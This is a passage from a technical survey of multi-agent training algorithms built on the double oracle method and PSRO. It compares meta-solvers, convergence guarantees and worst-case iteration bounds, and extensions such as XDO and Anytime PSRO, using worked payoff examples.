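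Suppose three policies have ratings of 3, 2 and 0, and the score between two of them is the difference in rating. Both players start from the even mixture, whose average rating is 5/3. The regrets are 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, so the next mixture is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Its average rating is 2.8, so the second policy's new regret is −0.8. That makes the second policy's total regret negative, and all the weight moves to the top policy, which is the equilibrium.

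Unlike the linear program, regret matching can run with any number of players. It can also work from the results of individual games, so Lanctot and colleagues did not have to store a payoff table in their parallel version. But in a two-player zero-sum game, its answer approaches a Nash mixture as it runs longer, with the same risk of overfitting.

### Stopping before the equilibrium

In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) deliberately stop the search early. Their solver starts from the even mixture and runs replicator dynamics until the players could gain no more than a chosen threshold by switching to other policies in the population. Lowering the threshold moves the result from uniform weights to something close to a Nash equilibrium.

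For A, B and C, the best reply to the even mixture is A, which scores 1/3. If the threshold, measured as the average of the two players' gains, is above 1/3, the weights therefore stay even. The solver may never reach a very low threshold, because in cyclic games like this one replicator dynamics can circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Wang and Wellman therefore cap the number of steps and use the best mixture found if the solver reaches the cap.

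In two-player Leduc poker, this solver reduced exploitability faster than Nash, uniform weights or projected replicator dynamics. Every threshold tested led to lower final exploitability than Nash, and those in the middle of the range worked best. Stopping after a fixed number of steps worked less well because the number needed to reach the threshold changed during the run. The solver also converged faster than Nash and uniform weights in matrix versions of four board games and in a network-security game limited to 125 prepared policies.

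Wang and Wellman's explanation is that the early-stopped mixture better approximates the full game. It is more exploitable than the Nash mixture when opponents are limited to the population, but throughout the Leduc run it was less exploitable by opponents from the full game. This can't be the whole explanation, because training against whichever mixture of the population was least exploitable in the full game did not give the best results. They suggest that this target may change too little from one iteration to the next, leaving the population with too little variety.

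### Rectified Nash

Balduzzi and colleagues had a different goal when they designed *rectified Nash*. Once a population can form an equilibrium of the full game, no strategy beats its Nash mixture, so training with a Nash solver stops making progress. The population may still be bad at exploiting weak opponents. For example, a population might contain versions of rock, paper and scissors that win their favorable matchups only slightly more often than they lose them. An even mixture of them is an equilibrium, but a more decisive version of paper would win more often against someone who always plays rock.

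Rectified Nash keeps the population growing by training several new policies per iteration, one for each policy with positive weight in the Nash mixture. Each new policy trains against only the opponents that the existing policy beats or ties, in proportion to their Nash weights. The aim is for policies to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". Training rock against paper, which beats it, would make rock more like scissors and reduce the population's variety.

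In Blotto and its smooth variant, rectified Nash outperformed Nash, uniform weights and self-play given the same number of oracle calls. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this by playing the final populations against each other, with each side using its best mixture. A population that does well on this test can still be exploited by a policy that none of the populations contains.

McAleer and colleagues show how this can happen. They add a fourth policy to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the other three by 2/5, so the full equilibrium is to play it every time. Starting from rock, rectified Nash adds paper and then scissors. The Nash mixture is now one third each, and the solver trains three responses:

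| Existing policy | Opponents it beats or ties | Best response | Its score | Fourth policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock and scissors, half each | Rock | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Paper | Paper and rock, half each | Paper | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Scissors | Scissors and paper, half each | Scissors | 1/2 | 2/5 |

All three runs return policies that the population already has, so training stops with an exploitability of 2/5. The ordinary Nash solver would have found the fourth policy at this point, because that policy scores 2/5 against the full mixture while the others score zero.

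The counterexample applies to the rule as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it in words. Their pseudocode instead trains against the whole Nash mixture but counts the new policy's losses as zero. Rock then scores 1/3 against the even mixture, from its win over scissors, while the fourth policy scores 2/5, so the oracle finds the fourth policy. Lowering the fourth policy's margin from 2/5 to 3/10 makes this version fail too.

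McAleer and colleagues also saw this problem in experiments. Rectified Nash rarely converged in random symmetric games with 60 policies, and it never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. It may still suit someone who wants a varied population for exploiting weak opponents, but it is a poor choice for finding an equilibrium.

### Sampling by the learner's win rate

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, chooses opponents using information that isn't in the payoff table of finished policies. Its method, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, tracks how often the policy in training beats each opponent. If the learner beats opponent $j$ with probability $w_j$, it meets that opponent with probability proportional to $f(w_j)$. Two choices of $f$ are

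$$f_{\text{hard}}(w)=(1-w)^p\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\text{var}}(w)=w(1-w).$$

The hard version, where $p$ is a positive number, gives more weight to opponents that the learner usually loses to. The other version gives more weight to opponents of about the same strength as the learner.

| Learner's win rate | Share of games, hard version with $p=2$ | Share of games, even-strength version |
|---|---|---|
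| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

Each opponent's share of the mixture changes as the learner improves, so the learner spends little time on opponents it has already mastered. A PSRO solver fixes the mixture before training starts, so it can't do this. The disadvantage of changing the shares is that the learner no longer trains against one fixed mixture. A low score at the end may only mean that the sampling has moved to harder opponents, so the usual stopping test no longer applies.

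### A choice that the payoff table cannot settle

Suppose the full game contains A, B, C and two more policies, D and E, which are not yet in the population.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the Nash mixture | Against the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.367 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Nash mixture gives half its weight to B, which D beats easily, so the best response is D. Uniform weights make E the best response. (A is next in line against neither: it scores 0 against the Nash mixture and 0.333 against the even one.)

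Which response is more useful depends on how D and E do against each other. Both beat A, B and C, so the equilibrium of the full game is to play whichever of them beats the other.

| Result between D and E | Full equilibrium | Runs with Nash | Runs with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| E wins by 0.5 | Always E | 2 (D, then E) | 1 (E) |
| D wins by 0.5 | Always D | 1 (D) | 2 (E, then D) |

With uniform weights, the second run in the bottom row produces D because D scores 0.4 against an even mixture of A, B, C and E, while E scores 0.375.

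The payoff table for A, B and C is the same in both games, so a solver that uses only this table picks the same mixture in both. The best response to that mixture is also the same, so the solver can't find E first in one game and D first in the other. This wastes only one run here, but Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such solver there are games in which it either has to add every policy or never reaches equilibrium.

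Knowing how exploitable the two mixtures are wouldn't help either, because they are equally exploitable in the full game. D wins 0.5 against the Nash mixture, and E wins 0.5 against the even one. The pattern that Wang and Wellman found in Leduc poker gives no reason to prefer one mixture to the other.

The other solvers produce the same two candidates, D and E. Rectified Nash trains three policies. The runs for A and C return copies of A and C, and the run for B returns D. Blending the Nash mixture with uniform weights switches the response from D to E once the uniform part exceeds 3/7, so the details of the blend matter. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a 2019 solver as combining Nash and uniform weights in one target, while Wang and Wellman describe it as choosing randomly between the two on each iteration. With equal shares, the blend always trains E, but the random choice trains D half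 the time.

The game also shows how a comparison of solvers can mislead. Suppose E beats D, and training against uniform weights has just added E. The population now contains the full equilibrium, so its population exploitability is zero. But if the final mixture is also uniform, it gives three quarters of its weight to A, B and C, and E scores 0.375 against it. Judged by this score alone, the solver would seem to have done badly, even though its choice of opponents was perfect. Bighashdel and colleagues report an argument for grading all populations by the same measure, such as population exploitability, whatever solver trained them.

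### Solvers found by automatic search

Since no rule is best in every game, some researchers have tried to learn a rule for a particular family of games. Bighashdel and colleagues describe two early attempts. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021) replaces the solver with a neural network. The method runs PSRO on many sample games and adjusts the network to reduce the exploitability of the final mixture. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) keeps several existing solvers and learns how to weight their outputs.

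Li and colleagues searched over program code instead. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from uniform weights and could change the training solver and the final-mixture solver separately. Each candidate's score was its exploitability on four small games. They then tested the result on 14 more games, running PSRO for 100 iterations with exact responses and exact payoffs.

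The search produced SHOR-PSRO, which is fairly complicated. Its core is a form of regret matching that puts extra weight on the latest results. It blends this with a second mixture that favours the policies with the highest current scores:

$$x=(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{regret}}+\lambda\,x_{\text{best}},\qquad x_{\text{best},i}\propto e^{u(\pi_i,\sigma)/\tau}.$$

During training, the blending share $\lambda$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and the temperature $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.01, so $x_{\text{best}}$ becomes more concentrated as its influence shrinks. Policies with little weight also get a small bonus.

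Li and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time. They report the average change in the logarithm of exploitability, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of games. The table gives their results for the 14 test games as ratios.

| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Exploitability compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | 18.5 times as high |
| Use the final-mixture solver for training too | 3.5 times as high |
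| Remove the blend with the best policies | 5% lower |
| Stop changing the settings during the run | 4% lower |
| Use the training solver for the final mixture too | 5% lower |

Most of the complexity was therefore unnecessary. In the second row, the final-mixture solver runs for more steps than the training solver, returns its last mixture instead of an average, and has almost no blending, so the result doesn't show which of these differences made performance worse.

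Li and colleagues used these results to write a much simpler solver by hand, PM-PSRO. It works like regret matching but compares each policy with the plain average of the population instead of the current mixture:

$$g_i=u(\pi_i,\sigma)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}u(\pi_j,\sigma).$$

It adds up these values, gives weight to the policies with positive totals and returns the average mixture. Its exploitability was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's on the test games, but about 9% higher on the four games used in the search. One would expect this pattern if the extra parts of SHOR-PSRO had been fitted to those four games.

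Because of the change of baseline, PM-PSRO doesn't necessarily find an equilibrium of the restricted game. In the earlier example, the policies have ratings 3, 2 and 0. Their average rating is 5/3, so the values of $g$ are 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3 at every step, whatever the opponent plays. The mixture therefore stays at (0.8, 0.2, 0), while regret matching moves all the weight to the top policy after two steps. PM-PSRO keeps some weight on any policy that is better than average, even if another policy is better against every opponent. This resembles the effect of early stopping and may help for the same reason, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

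In the full comparison, both new solvers finished in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. The alternatives were uniform weights, Nash (in two-player games), projected replicator dynamics, regret matching and AlphaRank, a solver intended for games with many players. With 100 policies, PM-PSRO runs for 2,980 steps, compared with 10,000 for the regret-matching baseline, so its advantage doesn't come from solving the restricted game more precisely.

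Li and colleagues also ran the solvers on thousands of random matrix games with three to five players, and the two new ones again did best. They left out two-player games, arguing that a linear program solves these exactly, so Nash would win trivially. That reasoning is doubtful, because solving the restricted game exactly doesn't make its equilibrium the best training target, as Wang and Wellman's Leduc results show.

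Neither new solver has a convergence proof, and both come from a single run of the search. Li and colleagues did not compare them with Neural Auto-Curricula. Their largest game has about 348,000 situations in which a player might have to act, which is small enough to compute every response exactly. If reinforcement learning were used instead, the differences between responses could easily exceed the 13% that separates the two solvers.

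## What responding to the Nash mixture guarantees, and how long it can take

The Nash mixture isn't always the best training target, but in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, a program that keeps adding exact best responses to it will eventually reach an equilibrium of the full game. In some games, the program has to add every policy first.

### Why the loop ends at an equilibrium

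Suppose the mixtures $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ are an equilibrium of the restricted game. Let $b_1$ be player 1's exact best response to $\sigma_2$, chosen from the full game, and let $b_2$ be player 2's best response to $\sigma_1$.

If $b_1$ scores no more than $\sigma_1$ does, then no other policy does either, because for every $\pi_1$ in $\Pi_1$

$$u_1(\pi_1,\sigma_2)\le u_1(b_1,\sigma_2)\le u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

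If the same is true of $b_2$, neither player can gain by deviating, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game and the loop can stop.

If one of the responses does score more, it must be a new policy, because if a policy already in the population could outscore the equilibrium mixture, the mixture wouldn't be an equilibrium of the restricted game. At least one population therefore grows in every iteration except the last. If the players have $N_1$ and $N_2$ policies in the full game and each starts with one, the loop can add at most $N_1+N_2-2$ policies. In a symmetric game with one shared population and $N$ policies, it can add at most $N-1$.

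The test requires no extra computation, since training needs these responses anyway. The responses also bound the remaining error, so McMahan and colleagues could stop early.

The proof does not use the zero-sum property, but Zhang and Sandholm note that without this property, finding an equilibrium of the restricted game is hard in general.

### What fails without each assumption

The first assumption is that there are finitely many policies. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, point out that this holds for neural networks in practice, because computers store weights with limited precision. But a network with only 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32000}$ settings, so the limit of $N-1$ additions is too large to help in planning a run. With infinitely many policies, the loop may never end. For example, if two players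 each name a whole number and the higher one wins, every response is higher than the last and no equilibrium exists.

The second assumption is that the payoff table is exact. If each entry is wrong by at most $\delta$, a score against a mixture is also wrong by at most $\delta$, because it is an average of entries. The difference between two such scores can be wrong by up to $2\delta$, so a policy already in the population may truly gain up to $2\delta$ against the computed equilibrium. The oracle can then return a copy of that policy, and the loop stalls. Counting only gains above $2\delta$ as improvements prevents this, provided the program measures those gains accurately.

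The third assumption is that the response is exact. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XDO*, prove a bound for when both the response and the restricted equilibrium are approximate. Their proof is for a variant of double oracle, but the same argument works for the ordinary algorithm. If the response is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best possible score, and the program stops when neither response gains more than $\varepsilon_2$, then neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ in the full game. With table errors of up to 0.05 and responses up to 0.1 short of the best, a run that uses the $2\delta$ threshold, here 0.1, could stop while a player can still gain 0.2.

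According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with the Nash mixture still converges, given enough iterations, even if some responses are poor, as long as the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. The program must then keep going after a failed response instead of treating it as a signal to stop.

A different part of the proof fails for other solvers. It is still valid to stop when exact responses can't improve on the players' scores against the target, but a response that does improve a score may already be in the population. Rectified Nash got stuck this way in the four-policy game.

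### When training finds no improvement

With reinforcement learning, nobody knows how large $\varepsilon_1$ is. In their neural-network experiments, for example, McAleer and colleagues trained each response for 40,000 to 100,000 episodes, stopping early if the average reward had risen by less than 0.01 over the last 20,000. Training can stop early under this rule either because the policy has reached the best possible score or because it is stuck at a lower one.

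Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define a weaker goal, the *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, in their work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. They treat this contest as a zero-sum game and solve it with a form of double oracle that uses trained responses. A pair of mixtures is a resource-bounded equilibrium if neither player can obtain a better policy by running its training procedure once against the other's mixture. If the procedure always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the full game. Otherwise, the mixtures may be far from an ordinary equilibrium.

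The proof that the loop ends at such a point assumes that the procedure always returns the best policy it is capable of finding. Real training often falls short of this, but comparing the new response's score with the mixture's can reveal some failures. At an equilibrium of the restricted game, every policy with positive weight scores as much as the whole mixture. Earlier training runs produced those policies, so a new run should be able to do at least as well. If the new response scores clearly below the mixture (clearly below zero in a symmetric game), its training has failed, and the result is not evidence of an equilibrium. A score close to zero is harder to interpret, because a copy of one of those policies would get it too.

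One remedy for a failed training run is to try again. Oliehoek and colleagues start each response from random weights, discard any that fail to improve on the mixture, and continue for a fixed number of iterations. The number of failures needed as convincing evidence that no improvement exists depends on how often training succeeds when there is one to find. If each run has a one in five chance of finding an existing improvement, ten independent runs will all miss it 11% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%.

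Repeated runs don't help if the network is too small to represent the improvement, but a larger network might find it. Oliehoek and colleagues tested this by attacking their finished mixtures with networks of various sizes, on artificial data with nine clusters. Even the largest attackers gained almost nothing, whereas small ones could exploit an ordinary pair of adversarial networks of similar total size that had been trained to convergence.

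### A game that takes a million responses

Even with perfect responses, the loop can take very long. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with the *bigger-number game*, in which each player names a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. With four numbers, the row player's scores are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
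| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest number beats all the others, so the only equilibrium is for both players to name it.

Suppose the population starts with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any higher number wins only 1. Because 1 beats 0, the Nash mixture then puts all its weight on 1, and the best response becomes 2. Each later response also moves up by one, so reaching the top takes seven responses with eight numbers and 1,048,575 with $2^{20}$ numbers, or about 120 years at one hour per response.

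For most of the run, exploitability gives almost no sign of progress. The exploitability of the Nash mixture stays at 2 until the top number joins. Population exploitability stays at 1 or more because the number just above the population's highest member wins at least 1 point every time against any mixture the population plays. It drops to zero only at the very end.

A different solver wouldn't be faster. Let $\sigma$ be any mixture of the population's members, and let $M$ be the highest number to which it gives positive weight. Every number above $M+1$ beats everything in the mixture by a margin of at least two, so it scores exactly 1, while $M+1$ scores $1+\sigma(M)$, which is more. The best response to $\sigma$ is therefore at most $M+1$, so each response raises the population's highest number by at most one, and every solver needs at least $n-1$ responses to get from 0 to the top.

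The game has a million policies but needs only about a hundred states. The players can choose their numbers as 20 binary digits, one at a time from the largest digit down, without seeing each other's choices. Each state only has to record whether the numbers so far are equal, differ by one in either direction, or differ by more in either direction, so there are at most five states per digit.

In Zhang and Sandholm's theorem, each player starts from a random number instead of 0. This saves too little time to matter, because the higher of the two numbers is on average two thirds of the way to the top, which still leaves about 350,000 iterations.

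### How much depends on breaking ties

In the bigger-number game, the Nash mixture and the best response are unique in every iteration, so no tie-breaking rule could shorten the run. Most of Zhang and Sandholm's other bounds assume that the program breaks ties in the worst way. The table gives all five bounds. In each, the number of iterations grows exponentially in $b$, while the number of states grows only polynomially.

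| Game | Policies each player needs for an equilibrium | Starting policies | Tie-breaking | How close to equilibrium the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of $b$ bits | Exponentially many | Any | Any | Exact equilibrium only |
| Bigger number | 1 | Random | No ties | Gains below a fixed constant |
| Bigger number, with every win worth 1 | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses | Gains below a fixed constant |
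| Tree of $b$ one-move games | 2 | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria and best responses | Gains below $2/b$ |
| Incrementing game, not zero-sum | 1 | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria | Gains below $1/b$ |

In the string game, one player chooses a string and the other tries to guess it. Finding an exact equilibrium is slow because it has to mix over exponentially many strings. But exploitability is only $1/t$ once each player has $t$ strings, so a hundred strings each are enough to bring it down to 0.01, however long the strings are.

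The third row shows how much the length of a run can depend on how the oracle breaks ties. If every win is worth 1 point, every number above $M$ is a best response to $M$. An oracle that always returns $M+1$ makes the run as slow as before. If it chooses among the winning numbers at random, a run from 0 to the top of $2^{20}$ numbers takes about 14 responses on average. An imperfect oracle could make the run just as short in the original game, where any winning number scores at most one point less than the best response.

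In the tree game, chance picks one of $b$ small games and tells both players which one it is. The large number of iterations depends on adding responses for the second player that don't improve its score. An easy precaution is to add only responses that improve the score by some minimum amount, and this bound then no longer applies. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether this precaution guarantees a polynomial number of iterations in games of this type, and whether double oracle can take exponentially long in any tree-shaped game without worst-case tie-breaking.

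Some variants of double oracle have a known rate of convergence, but it depends on how large the population becomes. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) discusses methods that adjust the mixture slightly in each round instead of solving every restricted game. With the earlier method, online double oracle, exploitability after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the final size of the larger population. The paper's own method gives each new policy the weight it would have earned if it had been there from the start. This improves the rate to $\sqrt{k/T}$, but only against opponents in the final population, and only if the penalty for adding policies grows no faster than $k$. In the bigger-number game, $k$ would have to reach $2^{20}$, so neither bound guarantees fast convergence.

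### When the choice of mixture causes the delay

No choice of mixture helps in the bigger-number game, but in other games a better choice would help a lot. Zhang and colleagues assume exact responses and prove two theorems about solvers that use only the payoff table.

The first is the result mentioned earlier, that every such solver has games in which it never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy. Such a game exists for any starting policy and any number of policies. The bigger-number game is already an example, with 0 as the starting policy. The second theorem goes further, because it separates the solver's weakness from the difficulty of the game. It gives games in which the chosen solver has the same trouble, but another choice of mixtures reaches an equilibrium in at most $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of policies that the equilibrium uses. ($S$ has to be odd,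 because the equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game normally uses an odd number of policies.)

A small change to the bigger-number game shows how this can happen. A number now wins 1 point against the number just below it and 0.1 against those further below, except that the top number wins 0.6 against every number below it. With eight numbers, the Nash solver still climbs one step at a time, because its target is always the newest number, and the next number up scores 1 against that target while the top number scores only 0.6. It finds 7, the top number, only after the population has reached 6.

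Uniform weights find the top number on the second response. The first response to 0 is 1, as before. The next target is an even mixture of 0 and 1, with these results:

| Response | Score against 0 | Score against 1 | Score against the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With $2^{20}$ numbers, uniform weights would still need two responses, while the Nash solver would need more than a million. The five-policy game showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

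This doesn't make uniform weights the better solver in general, since Zhang and colleagues can build a bad game for that solver too. Because the solver is a fixed rule, someone designing the game can work out its next target before deciding how the next policy scores. That policy must be the best response to this target but not to any earlier one, or the oracle would have returned it sooner.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the new policy the same score against every existing policy. Let $a$ be the highest score that an existing policy gets against the new target. Let $b$ be the lowest of the corresponding highest scores against the earlier targets. If $a<b$, let the new policy score $(a+b)/2$ against each existing policy. It then scores higher than every existing policy against the new target, but lower than the best existing policy against each earlier target. If $a\ge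 b$, the oracle returns a policy that the population already has, so the solver makes no progress in that iteration.

With the Nash solver, this recipe produces policies that score 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 against all their predecessors. With uniform weights, the scores are 1, 3/4 and 5/8. The last policy always beats all the others, so the equilibrium is to play it every time.

Constant scores make the game slow for every solver, because each new policy does better against the existing population than any later one. To prove the second theorem, Zhang and colleagues make the scores uneven, so that the final policy is the best response to some mixture of the first three. A solver given this mixture needs two responses to complete the set of three and one more to finish. For larger values of $S$, they replace the final policy with $S$ similar policies that have a mixed equilibrium among themselves,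 as rock, paper and scissors do. Each of these is the best response to its own mixture of the first three, so the solver needs $S+2$ responses in total.

The theorem proves that good targets exist in these games, but it gives no practical way to find them because the quick solver relies on the payoffs of policies that nobody has trained yet.

### Mixing at every decision

Zhang and Sandholm report that runs in practice take tens or hundreds of iterations. This is compatible with their lower bounds, which come from games designed to make convergence slow. However, those runs end at strong play, which need not be an equilibrium. In StarCraft, nobody can compute an exact best response, so a short run may have reached the limits of its training procedure rather than an equilibrium.

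Results are less favourable in small games, where exact checks are possible. McAleer and colleagues tested PSRO with exact responses on a game with two tables of rock-paper-scissors. The first player chooses a table, both players learn which one it is, and they play one round there. Each of the second player's policies specifies a move for each table, so there are nine policies. PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 runs with random starting policies. Three would have been enough, because an even mixture of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" is unpredictable at either table.

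The number of policies grows quickly in such games because each policy fixes a move for every situation. With ten tables, the second player has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ policies. PSRO draws one complete policy at the start of the game, so it can't combine one policy's move at the first table with another's at the second.

McAleer and colleagues introduced *extensive-form double oracle* (XDO), which builds a restricted game where a player can take any action that some policy in the population would take in the same situation. A solver for sequential games computes an equilibrium of this restricted game, and the oracle then finds best responses to it. A response that improves the score must use at least one action that the restricted game didn't yet allow. Adding this action opens up at least one new *infostate*, which is everything a player has seen and done up to some point. The number of iterations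 is therefore at most the total number of infostates, including those at the end of the game.

The limits guaranteed for PSRO and XDO can differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Suppose chance picks one of ten tables, both players see which one, and each chooses one of three actions, with one player trying to match the other. Counting policies gives a limit of 118,098 iterations for PSRO, while counting infostates gives a limit of 80 for XDO. McAleer and colleagues prove that XDO finishes this game in six iterations, because each response can add actions at all ten tables at once.

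These figures compare provable limits, and PSRO may finish far sooner than its limit, but it can't always be as quick as XDO. If the payoffs differ slightly between tables, the equilibrium may need different probabilities at each one. Each table has three probabilities, but the third follows from the other two, so ten tables give 20 numbers to match. A mixture of $k$ policies has only $k-1$ weights to adjust, so PSRO needs at least 21 policies in some games of this kind.

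In Leduc poker with exact responses, XDO reduced exploitability, the sum of the two players' gains from deviating, to 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations PSRO needed. After 150 iterations, PSRO was still clearly more exploitable than XDO was after seven.

XDO's limit is less useful when the number of infostates is huge. In the bigger-number game with 20 binary digits, a player who remembers their own choices has more than a million infostates, even though the game has only about a hundred states.

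Each XDO iteration also takes more computation, because the restricted game is a sequential game instead of a small table. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, show that the total computation can be exponential in the number of infostates even though the number of iterations isn't. They analyse a version that halves the permitted error each time the restricted game grows. The error of the usual solvers is guaranteed to shrink only with the square root of the number of steps, so each halving can take four times as many steps, and ten halvings about a million times as many. McAleer and colleagues' experiments with exact responses reduced the permitted error by only 2% per iteration, which raises the number of steps by about 4% each time. Tang and colleagues propose checking for new responses after a fixed number of steps instead. This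 makes the total computation polynomial, and in their poker and board-game tests it converged much faster than XDO.

For larger games, McAleer and colleagues built a neural version, in which a network chooses at each decision which policy in the population will act next. Reinforcement learning has to solve the restricted game as well as train the responses. In a version of Leduc poker with 20 identical copies of every action, this method reached lower exploitability than PSRO for the same number of training episodes. The advantage was smaller than with exact methods, because solving the restricted game took a large share of the episodes. However, the comparison doesn't count the 3,000 games per pairing that PSRO played to fill its payoff table, so it understates how many games PSRO needed.

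## Choosing a response by testing against outside opponents

A solver that uses only the payoff table can't know how its mixture would do against policies outside the population. As a result, adding a policy can make the Nash mixture more exploitable. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* demonstrates this with a symmetric game of three policies, here called P, Q and R:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
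| P | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With only P in the population, exploitability is 1, because Q beats P by a point. When Q joins, the Nash mixture puts all its weight on Q. R always beats Q by two points, so exploitability rises to 2. A mixture with two thirds of the weight on P and one third on Q would be much safer, because Q and R both score 2/3 against it and nothing scores more.

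In a nine-policy version of this game, exploitability rises in every iteration of double oracle except the last, so stopping before then gives a strategy that is more exploitable than the starting policy.

### Playing the least exploitable mixture

Anytime PSRO uses the mixture of the population that does best against its worst opponent from the full game:

$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(P)}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;u(\pi,\sigma).$$

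The exploitability of this mixture is the population exploitability, so adding a policy to the population can't raise it. A linear program finds the mixture in a small game. Large games have too many outside opponents to list, so the algorithm has to search for them while it adjusts the weights.

The program sets the mixture's weights by *regret minimisation against a best responder*. The weights start equal. At each step $t$, an oracle finds a best response $\beta_t$ to the current mixture $\sigma_t$, and the program moves weight towards the policies that do well against $\beta_t$. In the three-policy game, the best response to an even mixture of P and Q is R. P ties with R while Q loses to it, so weight moves to P. Once P has more than two thirds of the weight, Q becomes the best response and weight moves back to Q. The average mixture settles near two thirds P.

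The method's *regret* $R_T$ is how many more points it concedes over $T$ steps than the best fixed mixture would have conceded to the same opponents. The average mixture $\bar\sigma$ then satisfies

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}u(\pi,\bar\sigma)\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\beta_t,\sigma_t)\;\le\;\mathcal{PE}(P)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The left inequality holds because no policy outscores $\beta_t$ against $\sigma_t$ at any step. The right inequality holds because the least exploitable mixture would have conceded at most $\mathcal{PE}(P)$ per step. For standard update rules, $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero.

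This takes a lot of computation with exact responses. The paper's Leduc poker experiment used 100 best-response computations per iteration. Anytime PSRO therefore keeps a single learner, trains it a little against the current mixture, adjusts the mixture's weights a little, and repeats. At the end of the iteration, the learner joins the population. The iteration takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, and it needs no payoff table because the training games already show how each policy does against the learner.

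The guarantee doesn't carry over to this version. If the learner hasn't yet discovered R, the weights adapt to an opponent weaker than the real threat. In practice, exploitability still rose much less often than with PSRO. In a game where players choose points on a hilly surface, PSRO took about five million episodes to return to the exploitability of its random starting policy, while Anytime PSRO stayed below PSRO throughout. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two ended with about the same exploitability, but Anytime PSRO's curve was much smoother. These comparisons leave out the 1,000 to 3,000 games per pairing that PSRO played to fill its table, so they somewhat favor PSRO.

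Another problem is that the best response may already be in the population. At the safest mixture of P and Q, Q and R tie as best responses at 2/3. If the oracle returns Q, it adds a copy, and the next iteration uses the same mixture. At least one of the tied responses is always new, unless the population already contains an equilibrium. (If all of them were already in the population, its owner could copy the opponent's best mixture and concede nothing.) The exact algorithm requires a new one. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, and the paper suggests rewarding the learner for being different.

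### Efficient PSRO

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, arrived at nearly the same method, but their aim was to avoid simulating the payoff table. They call the contest between an unrestricted learner and a restricted mixture an *unrestricted-restricted game*. They prove that the learner's equilibrium score in this game can't rise as the population grows, for the same reason that population exploitability can't.

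Efficient PSRO mainly adds ways to speed up training. When a policy joins, the mixture needs one more weight. Efficient PSRO chooses starting weights that keep the average score as close as possible to the previous iteration's, because restarting from equal weights would discard what was learned in that iteration. It also continues training the old response network and trains several responses in parallel, each against the policies below it in a queue.

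They bound the mixture's average regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left[k(k+1)/2\right]}{2T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of policies. The size of the population hardly matters here, since going from 10 policies to 1,000 raises the bound by only about 80%. Their full convergence rate adds a similar term for the learner, with the number of policies in the full game in place of $k$. That term is only meaningful if the learner also keeps its regret low, which a reinforcement-learning run does not guarantee.

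Zhou and colleagues report that their method runs 50 times faster and uses a tenth of the data on Kuhn and Leduc poker, at similar exploitability. Skipping the table probably explains only a small part of the speed-up, given the 2.58-fold difference in *Simulation-Free PSRO*'s Leduc timings. The rest presumably comes from the parallel training, the warm starts and the details of the baseline.

### Adding a policy that randomises

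Both methods still add one deterministic response at a time, and some equilibria need many of them. *Self-Play PSRO* illustrates the problem with six policies in a ring, where each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. An even mixture of every second policy is an equilibrium that uses only three, so the paper isn't quite right that any method adding only deterministic responses has to add all six. With seven policies in the ring, however, the only equilibrium uses all seven. Adding a single policy that picks among the seven at random would reach that equilibrium in one step.

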